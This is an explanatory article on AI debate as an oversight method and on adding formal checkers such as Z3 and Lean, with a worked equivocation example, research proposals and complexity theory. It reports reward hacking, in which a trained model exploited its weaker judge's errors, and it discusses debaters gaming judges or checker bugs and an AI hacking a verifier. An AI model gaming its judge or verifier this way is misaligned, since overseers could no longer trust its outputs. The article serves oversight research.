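# Formal logical checkers in AI debate: what verified debate could and could not establish

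## Debate as oversight and what a formal checker does

AI debate is a method of overseeing AI systems in which two of them argue against each other over a question and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, decides who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). A formal checker is a program that mechanically tests a claim written in a formal language, such as the claim that a conclusion follows from certain premises. "Verified debate" is a loose label for combining the two, so that a checker certifies some steps of the debaters' arguments. No single established protocol has that name.

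### Why overseers want help

AI developers train models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving and colleagues distinguish tasks that a person can demonstrate, such as classifying an image, from tasks that are too hard to demonstrate but easy to judge, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. In still harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

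Replacing the human rater with a model does not remove the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems and used a weaker Google model to judge whether each solution was correct. They chose mathematics because they could look up the right answers afterwards. During training, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. The model had learned to exploit systematic errors in its judge, which is known as reward hacking.

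Debate adds an opponent who gains by pointing out such errors. Irving and colleagues base the whole idea on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings but not others.

### How a debate runs

In the original version, both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each agent to win more often. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

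Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge sees only the single line of argument that two strong opponents chose, not a full list of points for and against each place. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice who can't evaluate the moves can still count the score at the end, and they support the comparison with an analogy from complexity theory.

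Michael and colleagues ran the game with people in all the roles. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The judge first wrote down a probability for each of two answers. The debaters posted opening statements simultaneously, then the judge, debater A and debater B took turns until the judge chose to stop. The judge's score was the logarithm of their final probability for the correct answer, minus a small penalty for every extra round. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's side.

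When the debaters are models, the judge's verdict can serve as their training reward. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who argued that the solution was wrong. The researchers sampled the judge model eight times for each exchange. Alice's reward *r* was her share of the votes and Bob's was 1 − *r*, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. With Bob as critic, the judge remained able to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Alice's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic, and did not fall afterwards. This required a word limit on the critiques. In preliminary runs without one, Bob's critiques grew very long and he won on almost all prompts, because the judge favoured longer text.

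Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI or person argues for an answer unopposed. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF and had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Their human judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, they found no difference between the two methods. Newer debaters seem to do better with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about technologies that most people know little about. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, whereas consultancy left it near chance. Results were less consistent with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3%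 to 79.0%, though that drop was just short of statistical significance.

Debate therefore depends a good deal on what the judge does with the arguments. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the original paper, lists as limits of the method that people might be poor judges of even the simplest disputed facts, or might believe what they want to believe.

From the start, experimenters have given the judge some information that the debaters could not fake. In the first experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The debaters saw the whole digit and chose which pixels to reveal. A dishonest debater could pick misleading pixels but could not change any. In the debates about stories, a turn had up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software highlighted real quotes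 in yellow so that the judge knew they were verbatim. This highlighting is a very simple checker that guarantees a quote's wording but not that the quote supports the debater's point. A formal checker can guarantee that a conclusion follows from its premises, provided somebody first writes both in a formal language.

### Valid arguments, sound arguments and two kinds of checker

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* illustrates the difference with this argument: every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. The argument is valid, but it is not sound because both premises are false.

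On the dominant view among logicians, validity depends only on an argument's form, so a machine can test it. To find the form, one replaces words like "toaster" and "gold" with letters and keeps words like "all", "not" and "or". The truth of the premises depends on what the replaced words refer to and on facts about the world. An invalid argument can have a true conclusion, so if a checker shows that a debater's argument is invalid, the debater's answer may still be right.

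English sentences with the same grammar can have different logical forms. "Tony is a ferocious tiger" implies that Tony is a tiger, but "Clinton is a lame duck" doesn't imply that Clinton is a duck. Logicians therefore use artificial languages in which grammar matches logical form. Translating ordinary language into such a language is called formalization, or autoformalization when a model does it. A formalization is faithful if it has the same meaning as the original text. *Adequate Formalization*, a philosophical paper on criteria for good translations, starts from the point that a formalization depends on an informal interpretation of the text, which is "notoriously ambiguous and context dependent". Researchers have measured how often models get the translation wrong.

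The two kinds of formal checker that matter most for debate are proof assistants and automated theorem provers. A proof assistant checks a proof supplied with a formal statement, while an automated theorem prover takes only the statement and either finds a proof or fails (van Doorn, 2024, *The internals of Lean*). Lean, a widely used proof assistant, has a small core program called the kernel that only checks proofs written out in full detail. Users mostly write shorter commands, called tactics, that generate these proofs. According to the Lean manual, a bug in a tactic cannot make a false proof pass, because the kernel still has to accept the result. Acceptance means that the statement follows from Lean's rules and whatever the user assumed, while rejection means only that this particular proof does not work.

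An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a list of formulas and searches for a way to make them all true at once. In Z3, Microsoft's solver, the user declares symbols and asserts formulas about them. Microsoft's *Basic Commands* describes three results that Z3 can return. "Sat" means that some interpretation of the symbols makes every formula true, and the user can ask to see that interpretation, called a model. "Unsat" means that no such interpretation exists. "Unknown" means that Z3 could not determine whether one exists.

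A solver tests an argument by checking whether the premises and the *negation* of the conclusion can all be true together. If they cannot, the argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion is true in every situation where the premises are. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic* states the general rule that a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.

### One debate turn, checked

Suppose two AI systems are debating whether an inspector may license a certain water pump. Debater A, arguing for the licence, offers three premises: every pump that passed the pressure test is safe; this pump passed; every safe pump may be licensed. A concludes that this pump may be licensed. In Z3's input language, with `p` for this pump, the turn looks like this:

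```
(declare-sort Pump 0)
(declare-const p Pump)
(declare-fun Passed (Pump) Bool)
(declare-fun Safe (Pump) Bool)
(declare-fun Licensable (Pump) Bool)

(assert (forall ((x Pump)) (=> (Passed x) (Safe x))))      ; premise 1
(assert (Passed p))                                        ; premise 2
(assert (forall ((x Pump)) (=> (Safe x) (Licensable x))))  ; premise 3
(assert (not (Licensable p)))                              ; conclusion, negated
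(check-sat)
```

The result is `unsat`, which is easy to check by hand. Suppose all four assertions were true. Premise 1 holds for every pump, so if `p` passed, `p` is safe. Premise 2 is that `p` passed, so `p` is safe. By premise 3, `p` is then licensable, but the last assertion is that it is not. The four assertions cannot all be true, so the argument is valid.

Z3 will not always give a definite result on premises that begin with "every", because no procedure can decide all such formulas. But the premises here contain only a named object, "for every" and yes-or-no properties, and Microsoft's guide lists formulas of this type as decidable.

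A could use Lean instead, and would then have to supply the proof:

```
example (Pump : Type) (Passed Safe Licensable : Pump → Prop) (p : Pump)
    (h1 : ∀ x, Passed x → Safe x)
    (h2 : Passed p)
    (h3 : ∀ x, Safe x → Licensable x) : Licensable p :=
  h3 p (h1 p h2)
```

The last line is the whole proof. The part in brackets applies premise 1 to this pump and to the fact that it passed, which gives a proof that the pump is safe. Applying premise 3 to that proof gives a proof that the pump may be licensed.

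Neither check uses any facts about pumps. `Safe` is only a symbol, and both results would be the same if A had written `Blue` throughout instead. An exercise in the University of Washington's *Practice*, part of a course on solvers, shows how badly this can mislead. In it, a small function moves the front item of a queue to the back. Z3 can prove from the axioms for a queue that the function rearranges three distinct items. If the programmer mistakenly imports the axioms for a stack, which give the same five names different meanings, Z3 proves that the function changes nothing. Both proofs are valid, but the second describes a stack, and the programmer's software uses a queue.

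### The opponent's objection

Debater B, arguing against the licence, now objects that A has used "safe" in two senses. In the first premise it means that the pump does not burst, since that is what a pressure test is for. In the third it means that the pump meets the legal standard, since that is what licensing depends on. This is the fallacy of equivocation, an argument that exploits the ambiguity of a word or phrase that occurs in it at least twice, by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition. B rewrites the argument with two predicates in place of one:

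1. ∀x (Passed(x) → NoBurst(x))
2. Passed(p)
3. ∀x (MeetsStandard(x) → Licensable(x))
4. Therefore Licensable(p)

With these premises and the negated conclusion, Z3 returns `sat`. One model that makes them all true contains a single pump, with these properties:

| Property of p | Value |
|---|---|
| Passed | true |
| NoBurst | true |
| MeetsStandard | false |
| Licensable | false |

The pump passed and does not burst, so premises 1 and 2 hold. Premise 3 also holds, because it only concerns pumps that meet the standard and this one does not. Yet the conclusion is false. Logicians call such a case a counter-model, and one is enough to show that an argument is invalid. Lean's kernel would reject A's old proof, because it now supplies a proof of `NoBurst p` where a proof of `MeetsStandard p` is required. That rejection would leave open whether some other proof exists, which the counter-model rules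 out.

What A needs is a premise to bridge the gap:

∀x (NoBurst(x) → MeetsStandard(x))

In English, the added premise is that every pump that does not burst meets the legal standard. With this premise, the argument is valid again, though A needs the claim only for this one pump. The judge must now assess whether the bridging premise is true, which the solver cannot determine. The legal standard may only require that pumps not burst, or it may also have rules about leaks or about lead in the drinking water, in which case a pump could pass the pressure test and still be illegal. A question like this, which only a person's judgement can settle, is called a human-judgement query.

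A might instead reply that "safe" meant "meets the legal standard" all along. Then one predicate is enough and the original check stands. But the first premise now means that every pump that passed the pressure test meets the legal standard, which is a much stronger claim and raises the same question about leaks and lead. Either way, A has to defend a claim about the law. Stoneham (2003) argues in *On equivocation* that equivocation is an epistemological error, not a logical one. The pump example fits that description fairly well, because the logic is easy to settle on each consistent reading of A's words, and the remaining question is whether anyone has grounds for the premises.

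The checker was still useful. Before B's objection, the judge had a three-line argument in which nothing looked wrong. Afterwards, the judge had one explicit sentence to look into. However, B noticed the ambiguity after Z3 had passed A's version. If B had missed the double meaning or had no reason to raise it, the judge would have had a certificate for an argument that did not support the licence.

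### Where a checker could stand

The pump debate has one checker but does not specify who runs it. The debater making a claim could run it, as could the opponent attacking the claim or the judge, or every turn could be required to pass the check. These arrangements protect the judge from different things, even when they use the same software.

If A has the checker, A can test an argument before making it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) includes a modest version of this, in which the arguing model has a calculator and the judge doesn't during debates and consultancies about arithmetic word problems. A private check should help an honest debater avoid mistakes, but it gives the judge little protection against a dishonest one, who can lie about having run the check or run it on a slanted translation. The judge is better off if A has to hand over the script or proof so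 that others can rerun it. A doesn't have to write everything out in advance, though. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (2021) describes a protocol in which a claimer posts a high-level sketch of a mathematical proof and a skeptic challenges parts of it. The claimer then adds detail to those parts, down to a machine-checkable level if necessary, and collects the skeptic's bounty for a successful answer.

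When B uses the checker, its main output is a counter-model, which is convenient to give to a weak judge. The one above has four entries, so a person can confirm it by hand without trusting Z3 or B. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports something similar in debates about computer programs, where a critic could give the judge a specific input on which the proposed program fails. The theoretical protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) also has the opponent do the search. The opponent points to one incorrect step in a long computation, and the verifier has to check only that step. But when the argument is in ordinary language, B also chooses a translation. B could split almost any word that links two premises into two predicates and get a counter-model, even where A used the word in one plain sense. The judge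 then has to decide whether the split was fair.

A judge with a checker can test any step that looks doubtful without relying on either debater's report of the result. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a related case with a single AI and a human reviewer. The reviewer can question a premise, ask for support for an inference, or propose a counterexample. In their analysis, only checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim count as evidence, and a proof assistant is one of their examples of an exact external check. They also allow for the reviewer making mistakes when carrying out a check. That seems right for debate, where the judge is assumed to be the weakest party and might struggle to formalize the argument. A judge may also have the tool and not use it. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in three of the five pairs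 of models they tried. In the other two, the judge verified much less once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarize.

A gate would check each turn automatically and withhold it from the judge until it passed. Lean's `comparator` tool could serve as a model. Someone writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, and the tool then replays the submitted proof and checks that it proves that statement. Lean's developers recommend it for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Proofs from a debater that earns reward by winning surely belong in that category. But the method relies on a trusted person writing the statement, and in a debate the debaters write it. If A writes it with the single predicate `Safe`, the equivocation would pass the gate. A strict gate would also block the bridging premise,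 which does not follow from anything else A has asserted. A workable gate would have to check only the inferences and let premises through to the judge, labeled as unproved.

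## Proposals to join formal checking with argument, and the objections

Very few people have proposed giving debaters a theorem prover or a solver. Researchers have written a good deal about debate and about making AI systems prove things, but mostly separately. The most direct suggestion from the debate side is a few sentences that Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate paper, wrote in a forum discussion. Most other proposals concern AI output in general, such as programs or tax calculations, and have nobody arguing the opposite side.

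### Proposals about debate

Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham drew up a debate agenda at Anthropic that relies heavily on evidence the judge can check. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) describes a human judge who chooses between two answers and AI debaters who are each trained on the judge's confidence in their side. Debaters must back their factual claims with something the judge can check, such as a link to a scientific paper or code to run. The judge should favour an answer only after seeing a fully satisfactory case for it, and can stay at 50–50 if one debater argued better but left questions open. Bowman accepts that many debates will end without a result, as long as the judge is right when there is one.

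An audience member asked what would happen if both debaters were confidently wrong, so that A's argument looked right and B had no answer to it. Bowman replied that the judge has to check everything, including the logic, and that a successful case would often be "pretty close to a proof". This would make reliable debates long and expensive. Proof assistants check this kind of argument for logical errors, so they have an obvious place in the agenda, although Bowman's examples of evidence do not include them. Running code is a weaker test because it shows only what a program does on the inputs tried, and the judge still has to decide whether the program answers the question.

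Bowman also names two ways the method could fail. The simplest argument for the right answer might be too complex for any judge, for instance because it must cover exponentially many cases. Or people might have blind spots that training can't remove. A formal checker would ease the first problem somewhat, since a machine can check far more cases than a person. It would help with the second only if the blind spot was about logic.

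The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Irving works, funds research on debate. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists ten open questions about improving debate protocols, but none involves a formal checker. The same agenda includes the question of whether researchers could make informal "heuristic arguments" machine-checkable, but only for claims about a model's internal structure or the probability of rare failures. Irving (2025) invited Lean users to take part in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* and named two uses for verification, neither of which puts a checker inside a debate: hardening the software that safety work depends on, and formalizing mathematical results about safety.

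One reason may be that debate researchers mainly want answers to questions that nobody can check directly. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show in order to argue that debate training had made a system safe. They say in a footnote that people can probably verify many of a model's answers in fields like mathematics, but that they also want to use the model on questions where people can't.

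Debate breaks a question too big to answer directly into small pieces. In the discussion under *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Irving suggests that conventional software can handle some of these pieces instead of a person. If researchers understand a subject fairly well, they can formalize part of it. People first check the specifications on the kinds of question they are used to judging. Later debates use those specifications, as code or proofs, and rely on human judgement for a smaller share of the steps. Irving is sketching a research direction and does not specify who would run the checker or what would happen to a step that failed.

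Buhl and colleagues describe a weakness that such a checker might help with. A debater could define the same term differently in different parts of an argument, as in the pump debate but on a larger scale. If human judges see only the claims at the end of each branch, every claim may look true even though the whole argument is invalid. As with "safe", a checker would expose the switch only if the argument used a separate symbol for each meaning. Otherwise, the protocol would have to show judges the same definition of the term with every claim.

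*Elenchus* (2026) also comes close to a verified debate. A person puts forward a position, a language model challenges it, and the dialogue produces a formal record of which claims follow from which. However, the same person decides which inferences hold, so there is no separate judge.

### Proposals about AI output in general

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that the verifier check the answer while a person checks the question. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is so long and intricate that few people could audit it, but the theorem is short. If someone writes the proof in Lean, the kernel can check all of it, and a person only has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the theorem. Miranda admits that confirming this isn't trivial, and that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

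How much work this saves depends on how long the proof is compared with the statement. For Fermat's theorem it saves an enormous amount. In the pump debate, the Lean proof took one line and the premises took three, and the debaters disagreed about the premises. Miranda thinks mathematics can express most of what people care about, including love. Even if that is true in principle, a person would still have to read the formalization and judge whether it was right, which is hard to imagine for love.

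Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined the term "scalable formal oversight" for a wider group of ideas about auditing AI systems with formal methods. Max von Hippel, a co-founder of an autoformalization startup, sets these out in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* (2026). A shorter letter by von Hippel, *Proofs, Not Prayers*, gives the example of asking an AI for a calculator app along with a proof that it has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour. A theorem prover then checks the proof, with the advantage that the check does not depend on which model wrote the code or on that model's goals.

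Von Hippel acknowledges several gaps. Code may meet its specification and still do harm that nobody thought to specify against. A very capable AI might hack the verifier, so von Hippel and a collaborator have been running large numbers of test inputs through Lean to look for a proof of "False", which would make any statement provable. Many tasks have nothing to do with code, and no proof will stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon. The largest gap is that even experts find formal specifications very hard to write, and von Hippel doubts that the programme can work until writing them becomes easier.

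A commenter on *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* thought that no check inside a formal system can ever settle whether the specification captures the world, and that better specification tools therefore only move the difficulty elsewhere. Von Hippel agreed. Debate is, at least in principle, a way to examine whether a specification captures the world, so it is a little surprising that so few people have tried to combine it with formal checking.

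*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) makes a more legalistic proposal, "proof-carrying output", in which an AI system returns an answer together with a machine-checkable proof that the answer complies with a published rule. An authority publishes the rule φ, which a computer must always be able to evaluate. The AI's output *y* complies for signed inputs *x* exactly when φ(*x*, *y*) = 1. Before acting on the answer, the user runs an independent validator on the proof. The user also records a cryptographic commitment to the question, rule, answer and proof on an append-only ledger, so that an auditor can later establish what the user relied on and when.

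Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax computation, self-driving cars and recommendation systems. In the tax case, a proof can show that the amount due follows from the signed documents under the published rules, but not that the documents are genuine. Avni and colleagues explicitly exclude the authenticity of inputs, the correctness of the specification and all free-form prose. These exclusions cover most of what two debaters would argue about. The ledger might still be worth using in debate, because it would stop a debater from quietly changing the meaning of a term after an attack.

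*FormalJudge* (2026) applies the same general idea to AI agents, using a solver to help oversee what they do.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and what became of it

Several of these proposals draw on a more ambitious one from 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by David Dalrymple and others. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence, summarizes its three components. A world model describes mathematically the effects an AI system's output would have. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the output meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. Everything the AI system produces has to go through this check before it can affect the world.

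The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to show that this could work. The original plan was to run valuable systems under mathematical guarantees and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such a "gatekeeper".

ARIA has since stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for the workflow. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon exist anyway. Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme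 now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore aims for tools that help people audit these by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Debater B did much the same in the pump debate by splitting "safe" into two predicates.

### The case that formal verification is overrated

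Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests software by searching for inputs that break a stated property. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) favors formal verification as one method among several but disputes three claims that its supporters make.

The first is that people could verify the AI models themselves. Even a small model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the parameters as exact real numbers would make the job easier, but computers store them as rounded approximations, so the conclusions would not apply to the actual model.

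The second is that a world model and a specification would give safety guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, since somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world, and that it would be better to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. One of the talk's examples is Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

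The third claim is that AI developers could build verified software tools instead of general AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but expects machine learning to beat it at many tasks, so somebody would still have to deal with the risks of machine learning. A tool would also soon become an agent, because users could repeatedly ask it what action to take next and feed the answer to a robot.

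*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to this talk and to an essay by Andrew Dickson, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. It mainly argues that a world model can be inexact and still reliable. For example, a model might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof based on that statement holds if the statement is true. For DNA, it suggests checking whether any protein from a virus could help the virus through the membrane of a human cell, which does not require simulating a whole body. This check would err on the side of safety, since it would also block some useful gene therapies. In case the model is wrong, a monitor could compare its predictions with incoming data and switch to a more cautious system when they diverge.

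This is a good answer to the complaint that models are never perfect. It answers Hatfield-Dodds less convincingly, because somebody still has to establish that the temperature really will stay below 50 degrees, or that viruses have no other way of doing harm. The reply falls back on the argument that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least writes them down where people can inspect them. It also concedes, importantly for debate, that formally specifying safety for a chatbot seems intractable because natural language is so open-ended. It recommends the approach for things like power grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood.

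### Formalizing philosophy

Wei Dai, who has written on decision theory and the nature of philosophy, raised a different objection in a comment on *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Dai worried that human judges would face unfamiliar questions that call for philosophical reasoning, which people do slowly and often badly. When Irving suggested formalizing part of philosophy, Dai replied that nobody has a quick way to become confident that such a formalization is correct. Dai cited decision theory, which concerns rational choice, and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical account of ideal prediction. In both, formal solutions looked good at first but turned out to be flawed. Dai knew of no formal solution to a philosophical problem that had held up.

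Irving thought both examples had held up the way Newtonian physics has, which is wrong but gives good answers over a large range of questions. Dai answered that nobody can state formally where the philosophical theories are right, and that an AI relying on Newtonian physics for every physics question would do disastrously, especially against an adversary. Irving then proposed using debate to detect a theory's limits. Even if the overseers never learn the better theory, a debater might persuade them that the old one does not settle a particular question, because the question lies outside the range where anyone has tested the theory. The overseers would then decline to answer, which would limit what they could use the AI for. Irving acknowledged that this approach would fail if survival depended on having the better theory.

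Neither persuaded the other. Physicists could see where Newton's theory began to fail because they had measurements that disagreed with it. The nearest equivalent in philosophy is a thought experiment in which a theory gives an answer people find absurd, but people disagree about such cases too. Another commenter argued that ethics and decision theory may have no fact to discover, only a choice about what people want after reflection. In that case, a formal checker could show what follows from a choice, but debate could not show that the choice was correct.

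### Which objections apply when only some steps are formal

In a verified debate like the one sketched for the pump, the debaters formalize some steps and leave the rest in ordinary language. Hatfield-Dodds's point about model weights doesn't apply, because the checker examines an argument, not a neural network. The point about tools turning into agents doesn't apply either, because nobody is proposing the checker as a substitute for general AI.

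The objection to world models applies to debate in a weaker form. A gatekeeper needs a model that allows for everything relevant that could happen, while a debater needs only the premises of one argument, and the opponent can attack any of them. What the debater left out does not matter if the argument is deductive and sound, but it can matter if the argument weighs evidence, as many do. A debater might correctly calculate a probability from two pieces of evidence and leave out a third that points the other way. The calculation would pass the check, and the judge would depend on the opponent to mention the missing evidence.

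Specifications are at least as hard to write for debate as for software, and probably harder. People who commission a program usually want the specification to be right, whereas debaters are trained to win. This also makes von Hippel's worry about hacked verifiers more pressing, because reinforcement learning would reward a debater that happened to exploit a bug in the checker.

Dai's objection applies to any step where a debater formalizes a disputed concept. Debaters could leave concepts like harm or fairness in ordinary language, but they may not want to, because a judge might well be more impressed by a machine-checked proof from a neat definition of harm than by a paragraph on why harm is hard to define. A protocol could let either debater insist that the judge see such a definition in plain words and treat it as an open question. The judge would then know that the proof doesn't settle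 whether the definition is right, but would still have to do the slow philosophical reasoning that Dai doubts people can do reliably.

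## Mathematical models of debate and what a checker changes

Theorists study debate by replacing the human judge with an algorithm and working out which questions debate can then settle. They use computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The models leave out much of what makes people easy to fool, but they show which part of the judge's work a formal checker could take over.

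### Why one line of argument can be enough

Irving and colleagues take the judge to be an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI may hand the judge a solution to check, the judge can also decide the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Now add an opponent. Alice makes a statement *x* about the question *q*, Bob replies with *y*, and *H* outputs 1 if Alice wins. Alice can be sure of winning exactly when

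∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is some statement that beats every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play decides every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof is short because mathematicians already knew how to write any PSPACE problem as a formula of this kind, and the debaters take turns choosing values for its variables.

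Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are really 168. She must also say how many lie below 500. If she gives the true figure, 95, she is committed to 74 primes in the upper half, which contains only 73. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split it again. After about ten splits, a single number remains, which Alice claims is prime but is not. The judge has to do some addition and test whether that one number is prime.

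The full argument for the correct count covers every number below 1,000, but the judge sees only one path through it. That is enough because a false total requires a false count for at least one half, and Bob picks that half at each split. If Alice's total is right, she can answer truthfully at every split, and Bob has no error to find. But if Bob could not tell which half contained the error, he would probably lead the judge to a number that Alice had counted correctly.

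The judge needs to read only part of the path. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate a judge must read. In their basic protocol, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a calculation, and Bob gives the location of one alleged mistake. The judge reads the location, Alice's result there and the two inputs to that operation, which come to about 23 bits for a calculation with a million operations. They prove that, for any problem that efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Alice also writes out the judge's own reasoning, so that Bob can point to a mistake there too.

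### Doubly-efficient debate

The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real model has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* instead requires that an honest debater be able to win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem directly, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The verifier, an algorithm that can query people, must do far less work than either debater.

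The task is a procedure *M* that takes *T* steps, some mechanical and some requiring judgement. For example, to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, the procedure is to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, and run a statistical analysis on the rest. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires judgement, which the theory treats as a query to an oracle, a black box that returns an answer with no explanation.

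Debater A claims that the procedure ends in "yes", and debater B disputes this. They proceed as follows:

1. A writes down the state of the procedure at its halfway point, including everything needed to carry on from there.
2. B names the half that contains an error.
3. A gives the midpoint of that half, B chooses again, and so on until only a single step is left.
4. The verifier checks that the states A supplied are well formed and that the last step is correct, asking a person if that step calls for judgement.

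A procedure of a million steps takes about 20 rounds, since each round halves what is left. The verifier looks at about 20 states, tests one step and asks a person at most one question. The number of states grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, *T*, but the limit of one question stays the same. If B wrongly objects to an honest A, B still has to choose a half each time, and the path ends at a correct step.

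A state can be large. A second version handles fewer of them by having A write out the entire transcript, so B can point directly to a wrong step.

People also disagree with each other, so a third version treats their answers as random. At each judgement step, A states the probability that a person would say yes. B can stop the debate at any estimate that looks wrong, and the verifier then polls people on that step alone. For example, if A says there is a 75% chance that a rater would find a flaw in a caffeine study, and about 75% of the raters polled find one, A wins. The size of the poll does not depend on *T*, but it does depend on a number *K*, which measures how much a small shift in people's answers can change the final result.

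A constant number of queries can still be very large. With *K* = 1, the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million samples of human judgement for the one disputed step. The theorem is about how the number of queries grows, and a tighter analysis could presumably make the constant much smaller.

The guarantee also holds only if a person with enough time could have checked the whole procedure, and if the debaters can predict human judgement accurately. The designers list systematic human errors on certain questions as an open problem. Dishonest debaters could exploit these errors.

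### Where human judgement enters

Complexity theorists knew by the early 1990s that a weak verifier can check very hard computations with just one untrusted prover. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a verifier can handle the same problems as the 2018 debate result by asking a single prover randomly chosen questions. The PCP theorem shows that, for problems whose solutions are easy to check, a verifier can test a specially encoded proof by reading three randomly chosen bits. Given these results, the benefit of a second debater is less obvious.

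This is because both theorems become false once the computation can consult a black box. Their methods work from the exact program being run, and nobody has an exact program for human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains the intuition behind a recent impossibility proof by other researchers. Suppose a result depends on a thousand answers from an oracle and would change if any one of them were different. If the answers follow no pattern, knowing 999 of them reveals nothing about the last. A verifier facing one dishonest prover would have to ask the oracle for all thousand. If a second debater knows the answers, the verifier can ask for only the one that this debater disputes.

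A theorem "relativizes" if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same black box. The 2018 debate result relativizes, but IP = PSPACE does not. Chen and colleagues quote UK AISI's alignment team as insisting that only results that relativize are relevant to AI safety.

A formal checker is limited in much the same way as the classical theorems. It covers only the deterministic steps, for which somebody has written down the rules. In the caffeine review, it could check the statistics but not judge whether a study is badly flawed. Similarly, in the third version of doubly-efficient debate, when B disputes a step, the verifier polls people if the step is a judgement query and otherwise runs one step of the procedure.

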